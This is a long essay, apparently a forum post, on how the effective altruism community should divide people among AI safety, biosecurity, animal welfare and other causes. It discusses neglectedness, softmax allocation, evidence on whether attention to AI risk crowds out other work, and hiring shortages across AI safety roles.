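Neglect can also be a reason to avoid a problem, because other people may know, or correctly suspect, that nobody can do much about it. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example, since few institutes try to prevent its causes and many scientists think the problem is very hard. Hanson would have said something similar about AI risk in 2019. 80,000 Hours responds by asking why a problem lacks attention. It believes that society greatly undervalues future generations. If that is why AI risk is neglected, people who do value future generations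 have a good reason to work on it.

The word "neglected" is also easy to apply too broadly. *Everything is neglected* argues that almost any area can look underfunded if it is compared with the right alternative, and that donors should compare it with the causes they would realistically support instead. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft from October 2025, argues that many critics of the framework target informal versions of it. That is partly true. The formal version can't be wrong because it is an identity, but the difficulty then lies in estimating tractability for a field of its present size. In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, a representative of 80,000 Hours thought that objections of this kind probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing their order.

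### Errors, fit and mentors

The community of 200 in the invented example was right to put everyone on the first problem, given its weights. Uncertainty about the weights matters less than one might expect. If overestimating a weight is as serious as underestimating it, the community should use its average estimate. Even if the first problem's true weight is 2 instead of 6, about 193 of the 200 should still work on it, because so few people outside the community do. But if the true weight is 0.6, only about 70 should.

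A tenfold error is quite possible, because people tend to overestimate whatever they rank first, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. If 50 causes are equally good and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the most overestimated cause will rank first and, on average, look about twelve times as good as it is. Real causes differ in value, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but Gavin and Jan warn that it is often large enough to put the top few causes in the wrong order. A community that has compared many causes should therefore lower its estimate of the top-ranked one before sending everyone to work on it.

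Personal fit is an even more common reason to make exceptions. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Its scoring system allows a hundredfold difference between someone exceptionally suited to a problem and someone who could not be motivated to work on it. In the example, any member who would be more than three times as productive on the second problem should go there. The threshold rises as such people leave. With only 110 people left on the first problem, a member would have to be more than five times as productive elsewhere to justify leaving.

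*Against neglectedness* argues that people should compare pairings of a person with a cause, because how well the person fits the cause can matter much more than how crowded it is. This advice is sensible for an experienced epidemiologist but less useful to a 20-year-old student, who doesn't yet know what she will be good at. 80,000 Hours adds that people underestimate how interested they can become in a new problem. Fit also matters less for donors, since a biologist's dollar buys as much AI safety research as a programmer's.

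A shortage of mentors limits how many people a problem can absorb at once. If the ten outsiders on the first problem can each supervise five newcomers, and nobody can do useful work there without supervision, only 50 of the 200 members should join them for now. The other 150 would do the most good if about 112 worked on the second problem and 38 on the third. The limit is temporary, because some of the 50 will become supervisors, but it may last several years. AI safety organisations already had too few senior people at the end of 2025.

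For this reason Feng advises people choosing a career to ask whether a field is short of talent or money, instead of counting the resources it already has. The representative of 80,000 Hours who replied to *Against neglectedness* suggested combining the two by multiplying a field's money by its people and taking the square root. They reasoned that a field with a lot of new money and few new people might need another person more than before. If returns are logarithmic, however, what the next person adds depends only on how many people the field already has. Extra money makes another person more valuable only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically. In either case, the number of people is a better guide for a career choice than the size of the budget.

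The community should also keep a few people looking for better problems. Suppose five of the 200 spend a year searching, with a one in twenty chance of finding a problem that is as important as the first but has only ten people working on it. Their absence loses the community about 0.14 in the units of the table. If they succeed, the community can divide itself between the two problems and gain about 10.5, so the search is worth about 0.5 on average, more than three times the loss. The probability is invented, but the example shows why a community with one overwhelming favourite should still explore, and that a few people may be enough to do it.

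### Argmax and softmax

Gavin and Jan combine many of these reasons into a general case against sending everyone to the top-ranked cause. They call that policy argmax, after the mathematical function that picks the option with the highest value. They accept that it works for one additional person or donation, when the estimates are fairly stable and people already know all the options. It works much less well for a community large enough to face diminishing returns.

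They recommend something closer to softmax, which gives every option a share and gives better options larger shares. An option with score v gets a share proportional to e^(v/T), where T is the temperature. At a very high temperature all options get nearly equal shares, and at a very low one the best option gets almost everything. Somebody choosing restaurants this way might go to her favourite 70 percent of the time, her second favourite 20 percent and her third 5 percent. The community should start with a high temperature and lower it as it learns which causes are best.

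Softmax also reduces what Gavin and Jan call flickering, in which a small piece of news changes the top-ranked cause and people abandon years of training to follow it. They say they have seen this happen. If two problems had weights of 51 and 49 and the estimates swapped, everyone following argmax would change jobs, whereas a community divided in proportion to the weights would move only 2 percent of its people.

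Jan used a similar approach when he worked on Covid policy. He kept revising his estimates of the options and gave extra weight to actions that would teach him something. He and Gavin think some crises have a single decisive solution, but that others need, for instance, eight out of ten measures to work well. In the second kind of crisis, a group that puts everyone on the best measure will fail. If AI safety needs technical methods, company rules and laws together, the same reasoning applies to how the field divides its people.

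Softmax gives the same shares as the allocation formula when the scores are the logarithms of the weights and the temperature is η. Each problem's share is then proportional to w^(1/η). Diminishing returns are therefore enough to justify spreading people across problems, even when nobody doubts the ranking.

This also exposes a weakness in the proposal. Gavin and Jan treat temperature as a measure of ignorance, so a community that knew everything would put all its people on the best cause. That would be a mistake if the community did most of the world's work on these problems, because returns would diminish however much it knew. They do say that their analogy with the formal methods is inexact.

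Softmax also doesn't settle how large AI's share should be, which is what their readers argued about. With scores of 6, 3 and 1, the top option gets 95 percent at a temperature of 1, 64 percent at 3 and 43 percent at 10, so someone who wants a particular share can find a temperature that produces it. Softmax also doesn't account for people outside the group. It would send some of the invented community's 200 members to the second and third problems because those problems matter, even though hundreds of people are already working on them. And it can spread people too thinly when problems need a minimum number of people. If two problems each need at least 100, a group of 100 that splits equally between them will achieve nothing.

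A defender of argmax can reply that a sensible maximiser would consider fit, crowding, mentors and the value of exploring, and choose the best way to divide the whole community among problems. Gavin and Jan agree, and call this enlightened argmax. They doubt people can do it in practice, because few can make the calculation for themselves. They say many effective altruists just take the top answer from 80,000 Hours and adjust it a little for personal fit.

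Their best argument is that respecting only the top cause discourages honesty. People who would do more good elsewhere are tempted to claim that their own cause is the top one, or to persuade themselves that AGI is further away than they would otherwise think. The community then bases its ranking on worse estimates. Someone who accepts that a good division includes the second and third causes can work on pandemics and still say that AI matters more.

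## What the attention to AI risk displaces

The case for spreading people over several causes depends on the assumption that those who go into AI safety would otherwise have worked on another important problem, but many of them might not have. If a programmer leaves an advertising company to study interpretability, pandemic research loses nobody. Critics and defenders of the attention to AI risk both tend to speak confidently about what it displaces, but there is little evidence either way.

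### How crowding out works

Crowding out happens when attention to one problem reduces the attention another receives, which requires a resource whose total is roughly fixed. A researcher's working week is fixed in this way, because an hour spent on AI can't also be spent on malaria, and so is a donor's budget. The number of people who want to do good with their careers is less fixed, since an alarming subject can attract people who would never have chosen such a career otherwise.

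A further condition is that some of AI safety's recruits would otherwise have worked on pandemics. Even then, the loss to pandemic research is smaller if people who are nearly as good take the jobs they passed up. Suppose AI safety gains 100 people, of whom 60 would otherwise have had ordinary jobs, 30 would have worked on various other causes and 10 on pandemics. If employers can fill half of those 10 posts with people who are nearly as good, pandemic research loses about five people. That is small compared with AI safety's gain of 100, but it would be noticeable in a small field.

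Attention to AI can also help other causes. A donor who becomes more worried about AI may give more to biosecurity, because AI could help someone design a pathogen.

The best evidence would show what people in AI safety would otherwise have done, but there is very little of it. The organisers of one introductory course compared the later work of 342 alumni with their plans in January 2022, and found 123 working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 already wanted to enter the field when they applied, and the organisers thought the course had mainly helped them do so sooner or more effectively. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and the organisers thought most of them would probably not be in AI safety without the course. The figures don't show whether those people gave up careers in banking, biosecurity or something else.

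*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* comes closer to showing what work on AI risk displaces. The fellowship asked its 63 participants, almost half of them still studying for a degree, what they might have done that winter without it. Their answers included independent research, which suggests that some would have carried on as researchers anyway. But their plans for one winter are weak evidence about their whole careers. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* was still seeking collaborators to work out what difference the fellowships had made.

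AI safety fellowships could find out fairly cheaply what their fellows would otherwise have worked on. They reject many applicants who are almost as good as the ones they accept, so they could follow both groups for five years. If the people they narrowly rejected mostly went to technology companies, AI safety would be taking little from other causes. If many went into biosecurity or animal welfare, the critics would have a much better case.

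### Pandemics

Ajeya Cotra, who thinks AI is the greater danger, made the most specific proposal for moving people out of AI safety. In *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025), she suggested that a number of generalists in effective altruism, meaning people who are good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done, should probably switch to biosecurity. She was then a colleague of the biosecurity team at what is now Coefficient Giving.

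Cotra put the existential risk from AI at roughly 20 to 30 percent and the risk from biology at 1 to 3 percent. But she thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could greatly reduce the problem, such as stockpiling protective equipment, detecting new pathogens and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces. Such work is harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research. She thought moving from AI to biosecurity would particularly suit engineers, and people who were unhappy about how hard it is to tell whether their work on AI does any good. She said that biosecurity was not her field and that she was partly relying on a colleague's estimate of the risk.

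Cotra's figures allow a rough check. According to *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, Chris Bakerlee, a biosecurity grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that about 160 people work full time on existential risk from biology. McAleese's count of people working on AI safety, published a month before Cotra's post, was about 1,100, or seven times as many. At the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, AI is 12.5 times as dangerous as biology. If each doubling of effort removes the same fraction of either risk, one more person does about 1.8 times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity.

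Her advice therefore holds only if biosecurity is at least 1.8 times as tractable for the person concerned. That seems quite possible for a good project manager who can't do machine-learning research. The result also depends heavily on the inputs. With 20 percent for AI and 3 percent for biology, the two fields are about equal before any difference in tractability, while with 30 percent and 1 percent, AI is more than four times as good. If McAleese missed half of the people in AI safety, biosecurity is slightly ahead at the midpoints of her ranges.

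One reader asked whether the 1 to 3 percent included biological disasters that AI makes possible. Cotra thought it covered people who use AI to invent worse weapons, but not an AI that releases a pathogen as part of its own attempt to take over. She said the comparison is probably somewhat unfair to biosecurity, because defences against pathogens would help in that case too. The reader also objected that comparing the chances of extinction ignores other reasons to work on AI, such as preventing coups or making a good future better. Cotra agreed that these were strong reasons for people moved by them and well suited to the work, but said that most generalists in AI were working on takeover or ordinary misuse, which can fairly be compared with pandemics.

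Another reader doubted that biology could cause human extinction, and had found it hard to get anyone to describe a plausible way it could. Someone suggested mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise. This disagreement matters a lot to people who care mainly about extinction, but less to those who would also work hard to prevent a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity.

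Julian Hazell agreed with Cotra's suggestion in *julianhazell's quick takes*, though he said he hadn't thought about it much either. Neither claimed that AI safety had caused the shortage. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* came closer to claiming this, suggesting that too many people who work on global catastrophes may have moved into AI because it offers higher status and better career prospects. A commenter blamed the shortage mainly on secrecy, saying that people in biosecurity recruit quietly because they worry that describing a threat will give somebody ideas, so outsiders rarely hear a convincing account of the danger. The post's writer agreed that poor recruitment was probably the main cause, but added that money and the excitement of AI had influenced their own choices more than the strength of the arguments about extinction.

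That is one person's testimony, but it describes real crowding out. The shortage also has causes unrelated to AI. Bakerlee blames the history of the field. Public health specialists have mostly treated engineered pathogens as outside their subject, while many experts on biological weapons have been reluctant to consider threats that reach far beyond the battlefield.

Funding for biosecurity has grown along with funding for AI. Coefficient Giving increased its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. They have grown about fivefold in two years, nearly as fast as its AI grants. The organisation says staff time is now the main limit on what it can achieve, so the two fields do compete for grantmakers who could handle either.

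### Global health and animal welfare

The 2024 EA Survey's published results did not show which causes people worked on, but its co-author David Moss later shared a breakdown privately with a fundraiser for animal charities, who published it. The breakdown covers about 630 respondents who worked for an effective altruist organisation or directly on an important problem. Respondents could name more than one cause.

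| Cause | Share of these respondents who work on it |
|---|---|
| AI risks | 42% |
| Building the movement | 31% |
| Global health | 19% |
| Animal welfare | 18% |
| Biosecurity | 14% |

More than twice as many of them work on AI as on global health, although the survey's respondents as a whole rated the two about equally. This could mean that AI is drawing people away from global health, but there are other explanations. Somebody who wants to fight malaria can join a health ministry or a large charity and never come across an effective altruism survey. The figures also don't show what people did before their current work.

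Some people have moved from global health to AI. The best-known is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, gradually turned his attention to AI and later joined Anthropic. GiveWell has grown enormously since he left. Nobody seems to have counted how many less prominent staff have made the same move, so it is hard to say whether global health has lost anything that matters. The field has a very large professional workforce outside effective altruism, so serious damage is less likely.

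Animal welfare is more vulnerable to losing people to AI because its movement is small and poor. A fundraiser with twelve years' experience recalled that effective altruism conferences used to devote whole floors to animal welfare, whereas attendees today are lucky to find one panel. Moss pointed out that members' support for the cause has been rising. Both can be right, since people may care more about animals than before and still choose to work on AI. Another commenter said it was hard to build a long career in animal advocacy, so people do it for a while and then move to causes that can offer senior posts. If so, AI is attractive partly because animal charities pay badly and have few such posts, and less talk about AI would only partly help them keep people.

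Some advocates may leave animal welfare work because they have changed their minds about how best to help animals. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* lists moving into AI safety among the reasonable responses to transformative AI possibly arriving by about 2030. Its other suggestions include trying to make AI systems, or the people who control them, care more about animals. A headcount shows someone who follows this advice as a loss to animal welfare, even though she still aims to help animals.

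So far, few people work on AI and animals. According to *The state of the AIxAnimals field*, the animal movement has almost no technical talent, while many people in AI safety care deeply about animals. Only one small organisation works directly on how AI models treat animals, and it moved to Mexico because it could not afford the rent elsewhere. The main grantmakers pooled $300,000 for the field, and another fund announced a round of $2 million to $4 million for animal welfare. The people with the right skills already work in AI safety, so the animal movement could gain from the attention to AI if a few of them spent some of their time on animals.

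### Other questions about a world with AGI

AI safety may also compete with other work on AI. In a 2025 essay on effective altruism in the age of AGI, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, named several areas that have too few people, including AI welfare (whether AI systems can be harmed and what people would then owe them), space governance (who may use the resources beyond Earth), and the concentration of power. He has since made a similar case for work on the character of AI models. These models discuss ethics and politics with millions of people every day, yet a handful of company employees decide what dispositions they should have.

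The case for studying the concentration of power is that if AI makes human labour worthless, rulers will no longer need the cooperation of workers or soldiers, and whoever can pay for the most computing will have the most intelligence at their command. An army of machines could be loyal to one person. Many people would still have some economic power through their investments, as one reader of a version of this argument replied, but only while the law protected their property, and a ruler with such an army could change the law.

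MacAskill's list supports Hanson's complaint that too many people study the same scenario. It is weaker evidence that attention to AI risk crowds out the areas on the list, because few people would study the rights of AI systems or the politics of superintelligence without first becoming interested in AI. An AI safety researcher who moves into one of these areas uses knowledge she gained by working on AI risk. The areas probably do compete for the small number of people who already take AGI seriously and are good at philosophy, law or political science.

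MacAskill also observed that AI safety groups are displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports that the number of AI safety groups grew from almost none to about 70 within a few years, and that many began inside effective altruism groups. Some organisers made the change deliberately. *AI safety field building vs EA CB*, written by someone who had run an effective altruism group at Stanford and later helped set up AI safety groups in Boston, concludes that people who could build either kind of group well would generally do more good by building AI safety groups.

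The change could leave other causes with fewer recruits. A student who joins an effective altruism group hears about malaria, factory farms and pandemics as well as AI, and may leave with a different priority from the one she brought, whereas an AI safety group offers her one subject. But the older groups did not always encourage students to compare causes. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* complains that members did very little of this and largely relied on organisations such as 80,000 Hours, though few would admit it. If that was typical, students may have lost less than the change of name suggests.

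AI is also only one possible reason for the older groups' difficulties. *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* raises the damage from the FTX scandal and, in Sydney, fewer students coming to campus after the pandemic. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) says engagement with its programmes fell for two years before recovering in 2025. Interest in AI was still rising during the recovery, so AI was probably not the only cause of the earlier decline.

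### The charge that extinction distracts from present harms

The most public version of the crowding-out argument is that attention to AI risk draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information, lost jobs and invasions of privacy. It became prominent in spring and summer 2023, after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said people were using a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problems regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said the science-fiction narrative distracted people from areas where they could start work immediately.

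The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made the charge that June and gave two reasons. The first is that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves other communities out. Only the second is about crowding out, because the first would be a reason to avoid talk of extinction even if everyone had unlimited attention.

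A week after the editorial, the Washington Post asked how Stanford and other elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse" (Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). Critics quoted in the article made a complaint much closer to Hanson's, that people worried about AI obsessed over one kind of catastrophe and excluded many others.

Most people who made the charge did not explain how the distraction worked. Blake Richards and three co-authors tried to explain it in the magazine Noema. They wrote that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether talk of extinction replaces talk about other problems with AI, such as biased software, or about unrelated subjects, such as football.

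Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's present problems could also help to prevent extinction. For example, a rule that makes companies test their models before release could reveal both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. Some critics, though, object to talk of extinction whatever it displaces, because they think the risk is imaginary. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* called a focus on imagined long-term risks a disservice to people and to a planet that AI is already affecting, partly through its use of energy and water.

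### Testing the charge with attention data

An analysis posted on the EA Forum in late 2023 looked for evidence of distraction in policy, internet searches, social media and funding. The analyst worked in AI governance and admitted being closer to the people who worry about extinction.

In the most detailed part, the analyst used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, including present harms, critics such as Whittaker and Raji, and AI ethics organisations. The model controlled for general interest in AI, since a new chatbot can increase searches for all these topics at once. For ten of the 14 topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard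 deviations, and interest in the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic, rose by 0.4. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations.

The other negative result was a fall of 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics", which is small, but its 95 percent interval (-0.24 to -0.02) excluded zero. The analyst concluded that attention to present harms had not suffered, and named only copyright as a possible exception. Searches for copyright and AI ethics had both risen overall since the spring, so any damage from talk of extinction only slowed their growth. The analyst conceded that the model probably left out other influences and called this weak evidence.

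Critics of AI's present harms also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the months when extinction was in the news, and their organisations kept receiving grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grants take months to arrange, so some of this funding may have been decided before the talk of extinction began.

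The analyst did find one sign of crowding out. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks were on subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do handle them.

### Testing it with experiments

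Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on individuals in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

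Reading about extinction made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they considered more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
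|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not measured | -0.42 | +0.11 |

Because Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, they adjusted their results for the chance that some would look significant by accident. Only the +0.18 result remained statistically significant after the adjustment, and its direction is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The -0.42 result is the best evidence for the critics. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual threshold, but the effect did not appear again in the larger third experiment.

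*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it cites this study as showing that the distraction claim is simply untrue. The participants rated each danger separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose. They also saw only a few headlines, once, while critics such as Whittaker were complaining about months of coverage and lobbying.

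Warnings about extinction may also do little to distract the public, because the subject doesn't move people much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. A campaigner who uses her only television interview to talk about extinction may therefore lose more support for AI safety than she draws away from other causes.

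### Funding, hiring and legislation

Critics mostly worry about what institutions do, and neither the search data nor the experiments can settle that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, says that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that discussion of AI risk simply distracts individuals, but leave open its effects on funding, expertise, political agendas and regulators' attention.

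Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assessed step by step the charge that attention to AI risk displaces other concerns, and found it largely unsupported. They argued that ChatGPT's success explains the surge of investment in AI better than fear of extinction does, and that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down. They also noted that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accepted that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

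Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, but the examples are easy to check. They are also out of date, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models later that year. Neither event shows that concern about extinction drew attention away from present harms, since Trump's order removed protections against both. A better test would be to count the hours that legislative committees and their staff spent on each subject before and after 2023.

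Some legislators have taken the critics' side. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate threats, such as cyber attacks and child abuse images. The committee still thought catastrophe could not be ruled out.

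The evidence on researchers is slightly better. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. If the two fields draw on such different people, safety has probably not taken many established researchers away from ethics. Ethics also kept its share of conference papers while safety's share grew.

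The separation may be less complete than it looks. Roytburg and Miller sorted researchers by the keywords in their papers, and 51 percent of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Co-authorship data also do not show which newcomers would otherwise have gone into ethics. A doctoral student who would have studied discrimination in 2019 may have chosen interpretability in 2025 because it had more fellowships and better-paid jobs.

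## Research, policy and other roles within AI safety

A narrower criticism than Hanson's is that, among people who already worry about AI risk, too many train as technical researchers and too few go into policy, communication, management or operations (the finance, hiring, contracts and events that keep an organisation running). Someone can accept this criticism and still think AI safety deserves every person it has.

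McAleese counted 620 technical and 489 non-technical full-time equivalents in the field in 2025, which is not a large imbalance. Newcomers are more heavily technical. The April 2026 hiring survey that projected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows for the year included a guess that governance and policy programmes would produce a number in the mid-hundreds. If that means 500, the field trains four or five technical researchers for each person it trains in governance, or three or four if the projection already includes the governance fellows.

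### How the programmes favour researchers

An August 2025 essay describes how this happens. Its author had finished a selective fellowship for school pupils, expected to find a next step easily, and spent six months applying to other programmes without success. The author then spent about 30 hours studying the field's training and talked to people who run it. Of more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three were for people who did not want to be researchers. Those three were also the hardest to get into, each accepting at most 2 percent of applicants.

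The April survey found far more programmes outside technical research than the essay did, with roughly 15 to 20 in governance and policy alone. Some of them may be new. But the essay counted only full-time programmes for non-researchers, and many governance fellows spend their time writing research papers, so the difference probably comes mostly from how each count defines a researcher.

According to the essay, the shortage of programmes other than research fellowships does damage in three ways. Research fellowships reject people who are good at something else. Newcomers see which programmes exist and conclude that research is the way in, so thousands apply for fellowships while very few write to organisations to offer other kinds of help. Because a well-known fellowship is the easiest proof of commitment, employers choose former researchers even for jobs that involve no research.

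The essay suggests that someone at the 94th percentile in research, who would not get a fellowship, could well be at the 99th percentile in government or advocacy work. This is unlikely for any one person unless the two abilities are closely related, but the pool is large. If 5,000 people are turned away and their research ability is unrelated to their talent for advocacy, about 50 of them will be in the top 1 percent of advocates, and current programmes have no way of finding them.

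The argument about employers is weaker. The essay describes two hypothetical applicants for a senior management job. One did a research fellowship, became a researcher and was promoted. The other has a business degree, spent years managing people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. The essay objects that many employers would consider the first more committed. A reader with a lot of hiring experience would choose the first for a different reason: a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, but the manager probably can't learn enough of the technical subject to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and recalled that all the non-technical staff they taught mathematics to at an effective altruist organisation dropped out of the lessons.

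They are probably right about posts that involve directing research. They are less convincing about a head of finance or a press officer, who needs to understand why the organisation exists but not how to train a neural network.

Research also has a practical advantage for beginners. A commenter pointed out that a weak research project wastes some of a mentor's time, whereas bad operations work can hurt a whole organisation, which may be why employers are reluctant to let inexperienced people try it. Student organisers of AI safety groups already do operations work, so they would be natural recruits for it. But according to the April survey, most of them study computing or a similar subject and want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs pay better.

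### What employers say they lack

The essay's main evidence about demand is Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey of 25 leaders. The leaders rated from 1 to 7 how valuable various skills would be to recruit over the next five years. Leadership and strategy had the highest average rating, at 6.8. Management, government and policy expertise, and media skills also rated well, while most technical skills rated lower and philosophical training rated lowest, at 3.0.

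This is poor evidence about AI safety. The question was about the whole effective altruism movement, including its work on malaria and farm animals, which doesn't need machine-learning researchers. The organisers had also invited some of the leaders because they worked in communications and fundraising, and these leaders were likely to value media skills. The essay's author heard much the same from people in AI safety, though a few of them still wanted more researchers of exceptional ability.

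The complaint is also old. In 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), leaders of effective altruist organisations said the community most needed experts in government and policy, people with operations experience, skilled managers and technical AI experts. Six years later, the first three were still near the top of the list, but technical expertise had dropped, as one would expect if the field had spent those years training researchers. The change may also partly reflect who answered, since the two groups of leaders were different.

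The April 2026 survey covered the field role by role. Its author read every relevant post and document they could find from about the previous three years, and the quality of the evidence varied widely.

| Kind of work | What seems to be scarce | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers and research managers who can supervise others | Published interviews by MATS Research, among other sources |
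| Governance and policy | People who know both the technology and policy, and experienced political operators | Mostly unpublished data; the fullest public account dates from 2023 |
| Operations | Heads of operations and chiefs of staff | Unpublished data and interviews |
| Grantmaking | Grantmakers of all kinds, with 30 to 60 in the world | An estimate by a former grantmaker, Julian Hazell |
| Leading and founding organisations | Probably leaders; nobody knows about founders | Anecdotes |

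The figures on training are also unpublished: the acceptance rate of under 3 percent at many fellowships, the projected number of fellows and the count of governance programmes all come from the author's own research. The author had worked in the field for only four months and warned that much of the published material came from a few sources, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving. Several posts that agree about a shortage may therefore be relying on the same sources.

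The shortage of grantmakers is the easiest to check. If donors give AI safety about $1.5 billion in 2026, 60 grantmakers would each have to award $25 million, and 30 would each have to award $50 million. Hazell's estimate may be low, since Coefficient Giving alone has about 70 people working on AI safety, though not all of them make grants. Even so, a grantmaker awarding tens of millions of dollars a year will have little time for a $50,000 request from an unknown applicant.

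A shortage of managers is a normal result of growth. In 2024, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* drew on 31 interviews to sort researchers into "connectors", who open up new lines of research, "iterators", who develop them through experiments, and "amplifiers", who communicate and manage well. Organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted iterators, while those with ten to thirty also wanted amplifiers. If ten organisations, each with five people and run by its founder, grew to 25 people each and needed one manager for every six staff, they would need about 40 managers in total, and no programme would have trained any.

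AI may be changing the mix of roles in demand. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, discusses why iterators have been most in demand and why that is starting to change as organisations grow and coding agents make engineering easier. Employers told MATS Research that automation was raising the standard they expected of people. Both trends disadvantage beginners whose main skill is running experiments designed by others. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that the field could make easy gains by training amplifiers.

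It is less clear how much a research manager adds. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the median mentor reported getting 10 percent more done because of the programme's research managers, but valued their help at only $3,000 and estimated that it saved four hours. The managers may have helped the fellows more than the mentors, but these figures give little reason to think that management is the field's most valuable job.

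### How a field can reject thousands and still be short of people

One organisation received 670 applications for a single post on special projects, according to interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people on the hiring side. Yet some posts in the field stay empty for months. Both can be true if employers need a rare combination of qualities. Suppose a tenth of the 670 have run operations at a senior level and a twentieth know AI safety well. If the two are unrelated, about three applicants will have both. The real number is probably lower, because people who spent fifteen years running operations elsewhere had less time to learn about AI safety. The April survey describes employers as choosing between committed juniors and seniors who don't share the mission.

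The other limit is the shortage of supervisors. People who can work without a mentor could often be mentors themselves, so every organisation is looking for them. MATS's job advertisement *Recruiting Lead* says the programme hopes to double in size by filling more than 40 full-time posts within a year. This would let it train more people, but it will also be competing with its graduates' employers for managers.

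Employers may be making the shortage worse. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A hiring manager said each round usually produced at least 20 candidates who seemed ready to advance immediately. Someone with more than 20 years in public health was repeatedly told that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although the field says it lacks people who understand government. But one organisation found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly when it gave them real work to try. Most of the professionals interviewed had come forward after an earlier article about the field's hiring problems, so they are probably more frustrated than the average applicant.

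A 2024 survey by Rethink Priorities suggests that employers should be quicker to settle for their second choice. Leaders said, on average, that leaving a senior post empty would cost their organisation $1.45 million, almost $1 million more than hiring their second choice would. For junior posts the average difference was about $190,000, but the median second choice was worth only $95,000, which may be no more than the cost of employing them. These estimates depend on the second choice being competent, so an employer who has seen only unsuitable candidates may be right to wait.

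Making better use of rejected applicants would also help. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes a grid that sorts programmes by track (technical, policy or generalist) and by how prepared an applicant should be, so that a rejection could include a suggestion of where to go next. Its author filled in the grid with Claude's help and admits that some placements are debatable. Adding these suggestions would take little effort, though it can't create senior posts or mentors.

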